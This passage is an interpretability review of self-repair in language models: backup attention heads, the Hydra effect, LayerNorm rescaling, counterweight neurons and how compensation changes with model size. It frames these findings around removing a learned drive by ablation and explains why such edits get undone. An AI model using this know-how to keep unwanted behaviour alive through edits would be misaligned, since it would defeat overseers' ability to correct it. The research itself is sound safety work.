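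Despite the ROC-AUC of 0.941, the eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top 20 included about six. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be backups that Wang and colleagues missed. Holding the documented backups at their normal outputs had lowered the margin by 0.57 logits. When Gong and colleagues held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs instead, the margin fell by 0.90 logits.

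They also checked whether the heads they found complete the explanation of the circuit. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, measured how much removing the name movers lowered the margin, and compared this drop with the drop in the full model. The difference, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added their top eight heads. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50. But the top eight heads from the ranking without subtraction gave 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup, so low incompleteness is weak evidence that a researcher has found the right heads.

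The method is less useful for choosing what to delete. Removing its top eight heads along with the name movers gave margins that differed by an average of 0.99 logits from those produced by removing the documented backups and the name movers. For random heads, the difference was 1.24. Even with the name movers and all eight documented backups removed, the model chose the correct name 71% of the time. Removing the name movers and the eight heads ranked highest by the best gradient method cut this to 18%, but it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the documented backups did. A large drop in the behaviour can come from general damage, so it doesn't show that the edit removed the behaviour's own backups.

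No one has a comparable list of backups for other models, so Gong and colleagues tested their method on induction heads in those models. In each of eight models from six families, they removed four induction heads and then the ten heads their method ranked highest. This damaged the model's ability to continue repeated sequences more than removing the four induction heads and ten random heads did. In three of the models, though, choosing the ten heads by ordinary single ablation did even more damage. The method's advantage over simpler ones in GPT-2 small may therefore depend on how dormant that model's backups are.

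### The primary set has to be right

Conditional co-ablation finds components that compensate for a given set, so the researcher must already have the correct primary set. To test how much this matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When started from these wrong sets, the method ranked the documented backups worse than chance, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set also lowered the score, to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

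An incomplete primary set did little harm in this circuit. With only one of the three name movers in the set, the method still scored 0.94, because the backups already respond when a single name mover is missing. The method would fail with exact copies. If A, B and C each supply the full signal and the researcher knows only about A, then ablating B after A has no effect, because C remains. B and C therefore both score zero, and repeating the search doesn't show which one to add.

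Not every behaviour appears to have a compact backup circuit that can take over when the main one is removed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models that represent whether something is animate. After removing the main circuit from each model, the researchers repeated their gradient-based search on the remaining connections and found no other circuit that reproduced the behaviour to any meaningful degree. They caution that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many more connections or active on different data.

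For a learned drive, even finding the primary set is hard. Wang and colleagues could find the name movers because the task has a known right answer at a known position in the sentence, and because these heads write that answer directly to the output. A drive may have no such position, and if several components carry it equally well, ablating them one at a time won't identify even one member of the set. Restoring components in a run where the drive is absent could identify one, and conditional co-ablation could then help find the components that take over when it is ablated.

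## The Hydra effect and the measurement of self-repair

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were found using one kind of sentence, but two later studies found compensation much more widely. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured it in a model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. A year later, Rushing and Nanda measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. Both studies found that later parts of a network often restore some of what an ablation removes, though usually not all of it.

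### Measuring the response of later layers

McGrath and colleagues set out to automate ablation studies, which led them to examine how a network's computation changes under repeated ablations. They used a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each of their 1,209 prompts gives a subject and a relation for the model to complete with a fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball. For each prompt, they took the token with the highest logit in the intact model and tracked that token's logit minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

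They ablated the attention heads or the MLP of one layer at a time. Contrary to their expectation, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. The two were also poorly correlated until the late layers, so removing a layer that contributed a lot to the answer could have little total effect.

To find out where the missing effect had gone, they recorded every layer's direct effect in the intact network and again after the ablation. The compensatory effect adds up the changes:

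compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

The sum runs over all the attention and MLP layers after the ablated one. Suppose an attention layer contributes 2 logits to the answer. After its ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and a later MLP's rises from −1.5 to −0.7. The compensatory effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 logits, so the answer's logit falls by only 0.6 instead of 2.

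### Erasure and self-repair

The two changes in this example have different consequences for someone trying to delete a signal. McGrath and colleagues separate them with a toy model in which an earlier component has the value x and a later one adds a response f, so that the output is

y = x + f

In the intact network, x equals the input u. An ablation sets x to 0. The output stays the same under either of these rules:

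erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 3, the rules give these values:

| Rule | f, intact | Output, intact | f, ablated | Output, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both rows, x has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0. Under erasure, the signal doesn't reach the output even before the ablation, which removes it from the network. Under self-repair, the output carries the full signal before and after the ablation.

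In real networks, later components only partly erase the output of earlier ones. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. If ablating the first also removes the second's response, the logit falls by only 0.3x. This counts as 0.7x of self-repair even though none of the original signal is left, so a deletion can succeed and still produce a large repair score.

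### Results for factual recall

In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the later MLPs had lowered the answer's logit in the intact network, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated, which is the partial form of the erasure rule.

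They then repeated the measurement for every layer and prompt and, for each ablated layer, fitted a straight line relating its direct effect to the compensation that followed. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where the line accounted for 92% of the variance across prompts. The slope of the line measures the size of the compensation relative to the direct effect. Past layer 13 it was always below 1, which means that compensation was incomplete. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

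The relationship did not hold in the early layers or the last ones. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect, presumably because later layers depend on their output. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate for an ablation.

The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When the ablated layer was early, changes in later attention layers played the larger role. By layer 22, changes in the MLPs predicted the response better, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The 92% figure thus mainly reflects weaker erasure, which does not give the answer a new source. The growth of attention layer 20 after the loss of layer 18 is a bigger concern for removing a drive, because another part of the network then supplies more of the same answer.

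McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 replaced only the lost logits or also the information that layer 18 would have passed to other layers. That information could matter more than the logits for a drive, since one that works through planning would influence many intermediate steps before it affected a word. The paper also left open whether the same later heads respond in different contexts. If they do, a researcher could identify them once and include them in every edit.

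### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and prompts that ask for a fact test only a small part of what a model does. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. They mainly used Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes, and 1 million tokens from The Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. They also tested GPT-2 models and Llama-7B.

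Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, which has almost no direct effect on the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 logits to the correct token but removing it lowers that token's logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. For a head that was helping, a negative value means that later components did worse without it, which they call downstream breakage instead of repair.

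Most heads contribute strongly on only a few tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where the head does little. Rushing and Nanda therefore looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. When they ablated heads on those tokens, later components partly compensated for many of the heads in the later layers of every model, but the correct logit still fell somewhat.

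When Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for single heads in Pythia-410M, the amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for heads that showed clear repair on average. Some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token better without a head that had been supporting it. For some heads, including one with a substantial direct effect, there was no clear relationship between the direct effect and how much ablation worsened the prediction.

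They had suspected that the poor correlation in the DeepMind study came from ablating entire layers, but the correlation was also poor when they ablated single heads. They conclude that no fixed rate, such as "later components repair 70% of every late head", can be right, and they doubt that self-repair has a single mechanism. The 70% from the DeepMind study is an average for whole middle layers on factual prompts, so it can't be used to correct ablation scores elsewhere. Because self-repair varies, testing an edit on a few prompts and finding that the behaviour stops gives little evidence of how much of it other components will restore on the next prompt.

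### Repair by rescaling

Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention or MLP layer came after them. This happened in the last layer of Pythia models, where the attention heads and the MLP run in parallel. The only remaining step that could respond was the final normalisation, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller factor S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of such a model, Rushing and Nanda derive

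change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in the scale thus offsets more than a third of the loss of the head's contribution. The effect is this large because the rescaling acts on the entire logit, including the contributions of many other components.

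Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream. If the head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so its output points partly in the same direction as theirs. The output that replaces it is unlikely to point that way. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head contributed most. The LayerNorm scaling factor fell on about 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

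Across many layers and models, they estimate that LayerNorm restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They rightly present this as a rough indication, because it covers only the 2% of tokens where the head contributes most, which are also the tokens where shrinkage should be greatest. They also had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped values were too extreme to average. Their discussion describes the same 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if later parts restored 60% of a head's direct effect in total, LayerNorm's 30% would be half of the repair.

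Later measurements found smaller effects from normalisation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Normalisation supplied about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair. They scored the difference between two names' logits, which is often smaller than a single logit and so leaves rescaling less to amplify. This may explain part of the discrepancy. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the changes they audited to renormalisation. But they swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, and a swap doesn't have to shorten the stream. They warn that their figure does not carry over to deletion.

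Rescaling amplifies whatever is left in the stream but cannot recreate a signal that is completely gone, so it is a problem for measurement more than for removal. Researchers can control for it by holding the scaling factor at its value from the intact run. If an edit leaves part of a drive's signal behind, though, rescaling will strengthen that part slightly.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker erasure in MLPs to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and, for each token, found the neuron in that layer whose change contributed most to self-repair. This neuron had usually been pushing against the correct token, and it pushed less once the head was gone. They call this anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so looking only at the layer's total would have missed the neurons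 that opposed it.

A few neurons often account for a large share of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. After the ablation of one late head, the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely respond, while the other 40% change by small amounts that mostly cancel out.

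The neurons involved in self-repair differ from prompt to prompt, possibly because different neurons suppress different words. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Ahmad and colleagues later reinterpreted such neurons as counterweights.

A researcher therefore could not compile one short list of compensating neurons and delete them along with the head. Deleting them could also strengthen the behaviour, as with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

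### Whether important components remain visible

Self-repair makes it unclear what an ablation score measures. If later components fully compensate for a head with a large direct effect, the score is zero, and the head could be described as either irrelevant or important but replaceable. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is less of a problem than it seems for researchers looking for the circuit behind a behaviour, who only need to decide which components belong to it. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than all the others. If a head contributes 2 logits and later components restore 70% of that, the ablation score is still 0.6 logits, well above the score of a typical head that contributes 0.05.

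They acknowledge exceptions. Repair can be complete or more than complete on some narrow sets of prompts, or with some methods of ablation. A researcher may also misclassify components near the cut-off if the degree of repair differs a lot between components. McGrath and colleagues raise a related concern, that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, self-repair shrinks the largest scores the most, and the argument from heavy tails relies on those scores.

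Gupta and colleagues found a case of complete repair in Pythia-410M. When they ablated enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name, the rest of the model added back about 0.55 logits, leaving total support slightly higher than before. Someone judging these heads by ablation alone would conclude that they do nothing or are even slightly harmful.

Backup heads are another exception, because they may contribute little until something else is missing. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating a documented backup reduced the intact model's margin of about 2.6 logits by an average of 0.047, and by 0.104 once the name movers were gone. Ablating comparison heads had no effect in either state, so single ablation did give some sign of the backups. But it ranked them only slightly better than chance, because many heads unrelated to moving names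 also have small effects.

The argument from heavy tails is also about finding components, and removing a drive is harder. In the example above, an ablation score of 0.6 logits is enough to identify the head as important. But the other 1.4 of the head's 2 logits still reach the output, or weaker opposition has made up for them. A researcher could find the right head and still leave most of the behaviour intact.

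### Proposed explanations

Self-repair is puzzling because, as McGrath and colleagues note, robustness to ablation looks like a waste of parameters when a model is never ablated in ordinary use. The proposed explanations matter for learned drives because they make different predictions about which behaviours will have backups.

**Dropout.** Self-repair cannot be explained in general by dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as a cause. Chinchilla was trained without dropout or the related technique of randomly skipping whole layers, and it still compensated for ablations. Dropout could still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small. There is also weak evidence that dropout can have the opposite effect. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous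 layer wrote. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. The researchers suggest that dropout may be the reason, but these families differ from the others in more than dropout.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that, because each training step changes all of a network's weights, some steps may accidentally break a component that was working. This would act as a natural form of dropout, and networks that could tolerate it would keep performing well. If this is right, training would favour backups for anything that helps the model score well, which could include a drive.

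*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence of self-repair. It followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. Some attention heads partly or completely lost their function, but performance on the tasks generally did not fall. Different heads could carry out a task at different times while the overall algorithm stayed the same. This shows that a network can survive the loss of a head's function during training, but not that the loss was accidental or that a backup already existed, since training may have moved the function gradually from one head to another.

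**Side effects of unnatural activations.** Some apparent repair may be a by-product of spoofing, since training does not determine how a network should behave in states that no real input produces. Rushing and Nanda found that the LayerNorm effect follows from simple arithmetic, though they had first assumed that models were repairing themselves deliberately. They suspect that other cases may have similarly uninteresting causes. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, and replacing only a component's effect along particular paths where possible.

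LayerNorm explains only part of the repair, and some compensation comes from mechanisms that also operate in ordinary use. The reversals between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe occur in intact models on nearly every token. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing output. They caution that removal is an unnatural state and that this last response may have a different cause.

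**Iterative inference.** Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour a hypothesis that they trace to research from 2017 and 2018 on residual networks, the broader class that includes transformers. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Many components in different layers can then make similar corrections, and whichever comes first does so. If an ablation removes that component, the error remains, and a later component can correct it. The explanation that backup name mover heads respond to the same cue as the regular ones is a special case of this hypothesis. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how models normally make predictions, and training would not need to reward robustness to produce it.

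Several findings fit this picture:

- Predictions develop gradually. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, converted the residual stream into predictions at intermediate layers. Early layers mostly favoured common words, which later layers replaced with words that suited the context.
- Models tolerate missing layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training. Models with more layers were more robust.
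- Some heads do less once their work appears to be done. Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to the stream that the head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the prediction, and its contribution fell further as they added more. Other heads did the opposite and contributed more.

The first two findings would also be expected if models simply held several copies of the same information, so they don't specifically support iterative inference. The third is more specific because it suggests that a head's output can signal that a task is complete, though only some heads behave this way.

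There is also evidence from transformers that make predictions from tables of data rather than language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that later layers in these models compensated when a middle or late layer was skipped, but not when an early one was. It also reports that a model that applied a single layer repeatedly performed about as well as one with six different layers. We would expect this if all the layers made the same kind of improvement, although the early layers seem to do something that the others can't replace.

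Rushing and Nanda describe the evidence against the hypothesis as substantial too. Later components do not seem to compensate for previous-token heads or induction heads, perhaps because nearly every text requires them and the model has heads dedicated to them. Some tasks also require heads to act in a particular order. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads depend on information from earlier heads and must deliver their output before the name movers run. A later head can't easily take over such a step, because the components that needed the result have already run.

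If iterative inference accounts for much of self-repair, a drive's ability to survive ablation would depend on how the network implements it. If the drive simply makes certain words or actions more likely, many components in later layers could substitute for an ablated one. A drive that depends on a long chain of steps might have few such substitutes, and ablating an early step could disable it within a single pass through the network, though an agent might still complete the missed step on a later pass.

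## Where compensation comes from and how it changes with model size

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that it does, and that the mechanism is a counterweight that opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength. The rival view is that a network contains dormant backups that activate when the usual components fail. The two views differ on what a researcher could learn before making an edit.

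A month later, Gupta and colleagues reported that larger models make up for less of a similar loss, at least on the name-completion task.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They defined the margin as the logit of the right verdict minus the logit of the wrong one.

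The researchers found one or two MLP neurons in each model, called the core, that support the right verdict on both kinds of statement. When they replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, the margin fell by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model. This swap both removes the original signal and inserts the opposite one. If the margin falls steadily as the signal weakens, deletion alone would reduce it by about half as much.

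To vary the amount they removed, they set the core's activation to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

Here a is the normal activation, a′ is the activation on the partner statement, and λ is the dose, which runs from 1 (normal) through 0 (signal deleted) to −1 (signal reversed). If a neuron has a = 6 and a′ = 2, a dose of 0 gives 4 and a dose of −1 gives 2. Zero ablation of this neuron would be a dose of −2, a stronger push towards the wrong verdict than a complete swap.

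Mean ablation of name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small gave an average dose close to 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Resample ablation with a balanced set of prompts tends to give a dose near 1 or −1 at random, so it either leaves the signal almost unchanged or reverses it. This could be one reason McGrath and colleagues saw such different effects from one replacement to the next.

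### How a later unit's contribution changes

To measure a later unit, Ahmad and colleagues first held the core at a chosen dose. They then replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the core at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. That fall is the unit's contribution E, which is positive if the unit supports the right verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, roughly the range of natural activations, the contributions came close to a straight line:

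E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, so it must come from information that reaches the unit by other routes. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal affects the verdict through the unit. A unit with a positive slope (a relay) passes the signal on, while a unit with a negative slope (a counterweight) works against it.

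Neuron 8972 in layer 23 of Llama is a counterweight that lowers the logits of words such as "lie" and "lying". Its intercept is −0.015 and its slope is −0.032, so in the intact model it contributes −0.015 − 0.032 = −0.047 logits, a slight push against the right verdict. With the core's signal deleted it contributes −0.015, and with the signal reversed it contributes +0.017. The main text of the paper gives a larger change for this neuron, from −0.10 to +0.25, but those figures combine the results for true and false statements, and the second comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range in which the linear fit holds.

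These are the fitted values for that neuron and three others, in logits per statement:

| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | Signal deleted (λ = 0) | Signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Qwen, layer 27, 13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral, layer 24, 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
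| Mistral, layer 24, 5072 | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

Deleting the core's signal in Qwen would raise neuron 13033's contribution by 1.16 logits. This would count as self-repair in an ablation study, although the neuron's contribution would still be 1.79 logits against the right verdict.

Mistral's neuron 4907 also has a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. But it hardly opposes the verdict in the intact model, because the support it gets from other routes almost cancels its opposition to the core. Ablating it alone would therefore show almost no effect. Once the core's signal is gone, the neuron supports the right verdict by 0.095 logits, so it acts as a backup when someone tries to remove the behaviour.

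By the fitted values, 19 of the 52 counterweights would support the verdict if the core's signal were deleted, though all but three would do so by 0.015 logits or less. The slope alone therefore does not show whether a unit would keep a behaviour going, but the intercept does if the linear fit still holds when the signal is deleted.

### How well the line fits

The units came from a search of the models' weights for neurons and attention directions whose output makes words for truth or falsity more or less likely. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for units in general, because Ahmad and colleagues kept only those with readable labels.

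The lines, each fitted to the doses 1, 0 and −1, explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in new measurements at ½ and −½. The contributions changed smoothly with dose, whereas a backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would have stayed flat and then risen. But the contributions did not follow perfectly straight lines. Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose predicted the results with about a quarter of the fitted lines' weighted squared error. The test supports a gradual response more than it supports this exact formula.

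The weights also gave some indication of which units would respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core adds to the residual stream with the vectors each later unit uses to read from it. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures rank the units in the same order.) The comparison does not give the sign or size of a slope, and it misses signals that reach a unit through attention patterns. It also correlates about as strongly with a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it may reflect the unit's general importance.

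The counterweights appear to form during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. The same units responded in the base versions of the four models, which had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Work by Patrawala and colleagues on opposition between neighbouring layers also suggests that the effect starts in pretraining. In the open model OLMo 7B, they found no consistent opposition after 5% of pretraining, but it appeared in the middle layers by 21% and then grew stronger and spread. A layer cancels some directions of the previous layer's output almost completely and reinforces a smaller set of others. They suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, which would explain why a network learns opposition even if nothing is ablated during training.

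The importance of the counterweights varies greatly between models. With the core's signal reversed, a single neuron in Gemma supplied 31% of the margin that remained on true statements, while neuron 8972 in Llama supplied 1.7%. Ahmad and colleagues did not show that such units account for all the self-repair in any model. Their main experiments cover one true-or-false task and one answer position. They conjecture that the same mechanism explains why models partly recover after researchers ablate a refusal direction, but they did not test this.

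### Standing opposition or recruited backups

Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers in GPT-2 small as dormant heads that ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues tested many of the same heads by swapping the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. The responses of seven of the ten later heads they measured, including several documented backups, each fit a straight line with a negative slope. They conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was active all along.

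The backups support this view because they already contribute to the answer in the intact model, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. We would expect neither if the backups switched on only after the last name mover was gone. The view fits head 10.7 especially well, since in ordinary text it suppresses whatever the model is about to copy. Its slope of −0.886 was seven times that of any other head and made up about two thirds of the ten slopes combined.

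Head 11.10, which also suppresses names, appeared to be an exception because it first contributed less and then more as the dose fell. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal in head 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear. This supported the idea, because it showed that head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change before it reached 11.10.

Released opposition is a less convincing explanation for heads that already supported the correct answer. The eight documented backup heads' support for the correct name rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that increase is new support, whatever its cause. McDougall and colleagues noted that such heads have no large negative effect in the intact model and treated backup and copy suppression as separate mechanisms.

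The two sets of measurements are also hard to compare head by head. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in two of the documented backups, heads 10.1 and 10.6, whereas Gong and colleagues report the tripled contribution for all eight backups together. The other backups may account for most of that increase. The experiments also used different methods. One swapped the signal in two name movers and measured total effects, while the other deleted all three name movers and measured direct effects.

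An experiment by Gupta and colleagues in Pythia models separates the two mechanisms more clearly. They removed the output of the heads that retrieve the correct name, but only from the input of selected later heads, so the rest of the network still received it. Copy-suppression heads still reduced their suppression. The contribution of the backup heads, which had risen after a full ablation, barely changed or fell slightly. The backup heads thus seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network rather than directly to the missing signal.

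This result counts against the simplest form of Rushing and Nanda's explanation, in which the name movers' output itself cancels a cue that later heads would otherwise read. It also suggests that comparing the weights of a backup with those of the heads it replaces might not reveal the connection. In GPT-2 small, though, such a comparison ranked the ten heads well, with a correlation of 0.82 for the weights that determine where a head attends.

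The disagreement is narrower than the terms suggest, because a head can have a standing coupling and also be a backup. Even the perfectly dormant backup that Gong and colleagues constructed for their proof can fit the straight line. That backup contributes nothing while the primary components are intact and its full value w once they are gone. If its contribution grows steadily as they weaken, then

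E(λ) = w − wλ

which is the line with own = w and γ = −w. Mistral's neuron 4907, with values of 0.095 and −0.093, is very close to this pattern.

The two views conflict only over components that stay silent while the primary signal weakens and become active once most of it is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their results do not rule it out. For the units that either group measured in steps, the evidence favours a gradual response. But units with readable labels and backups with known effects are the ones researchers could already find, so they are a poor sample for estimating how common genuine gating is.

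### An account of where the loss goes

To compare models of different sizes, Gupta and colleagues needed to separate the damage from the compensation. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name. The margin is again the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. They split the result exactly:

H = D − R − B − N

- **D, the deficit,** is the direct contribution to the margin that the ablated heads lose.
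- **R, the release,** is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract after the ablation.
- **B, the backup response,** is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- **N, normalisation,** is the part of the change that comes from rescaling the final residual stream.
- **H, the harm,** is the fall in the margin that remains at the output.

The total repair is the sum of R, B and N, each of which is positive when it offsets the loss. R covers a known form of standing opposition. B includes both recruited backups and MLP neurons that oppose the answer less, so it does not measure the backups alone.

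They applied this to six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. Ablating the same number of heads would have removed different amounts in different models, so they adjusted the ablations to remove about 0.8 logits from each. The intact margins ranged from about 4 to 5 logits. On 2,000 new prompts, the averages were:

| Model | D | R | B | N | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
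| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, so their margins ended slightly higher than before. In the three larger models, between 54% and 68% of the loss reached the output. Most of the drop in compensation occurred between the 1.4B and 2.8B models.

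A separate comparison at a deficit of 0.5 logits showed a similar contrast. The 410M model repaired about 0.55 logits, while in the 12B model about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained unrepaired.

### Why larger models restore less

Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to suppression that is already present before ablation. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the margin, or 25%. In the 12B model they subtract about 0.2 logits, or 5%, so an ablation has much less suppression to release.

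The paper proposes that smaller models need more suppression because they overshoot. In the four smaller models, the margin between the correct name and the repeated name was larger partway through the layers than at the output. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was largest at the output. The overshoot and the suppression also tended to develop together during training, which fits the hypothesis but does not show that one causes the other. However, the overshoot disappeared when the correct name was compared with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name.

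Suppression cannot explain the whole pattern, because the 1B and 1.4B models released almost none of it in the main experiment and still repaired everything through B. The change between 1.4B and 2.8B was in the backup response, which fell from 0.75 logits to 0.18.

However, larger models still have backups. Gupta and colleagues selected the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response to the ablation and froze those heads at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. In a further test, they also froze the copy-suppression heads.

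| Model | Backup heads held | H, free to respond | H, backups held | H, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 1 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 14 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Preventing the backups from responding increased the harm in every model. In the 12B model, it added about 0.30 logits of harm, although the net response of all the attention heads was only 0.07. This may be because some heads reduced the harm while others increased it, so their effects mostly cancelled in the total. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

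In the 1B model, a single backup head supplied nearly all of the positive response, yet holding it fixed made little difference. Holding the copy-suppression heads fixed as well raised the harm to 0.815 logits, about the full deficit. The two forms of repair seem able to replace each other. The copy-suppression heads suppress less only when the backup head does not supply the missing support. A researcher who disabled only the backup head could therefore wrongly conclude that it did not matter.

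The increase from 1 head to 34 partly reflects the models' sizes. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and Pythia-12B has 1,440. The 34 heads in the largest model are about 2.4% of its total, almost the same share as the 9 out of 384 in the 410M model. But an edit has to account for every one of these heads, and finding all 34 is harder than finding one.

### How far the scaling result extends

The trend also appeared when Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads without deleting them, by rounding their weights to 4-bit precision, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125M parameters to 98% at 6.7B.

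When half of all the attention heads were removed instead, larger models showed less repair if the removed set included many of the most important retrieval heads. For random sets, repair showed no clear trend with model size.

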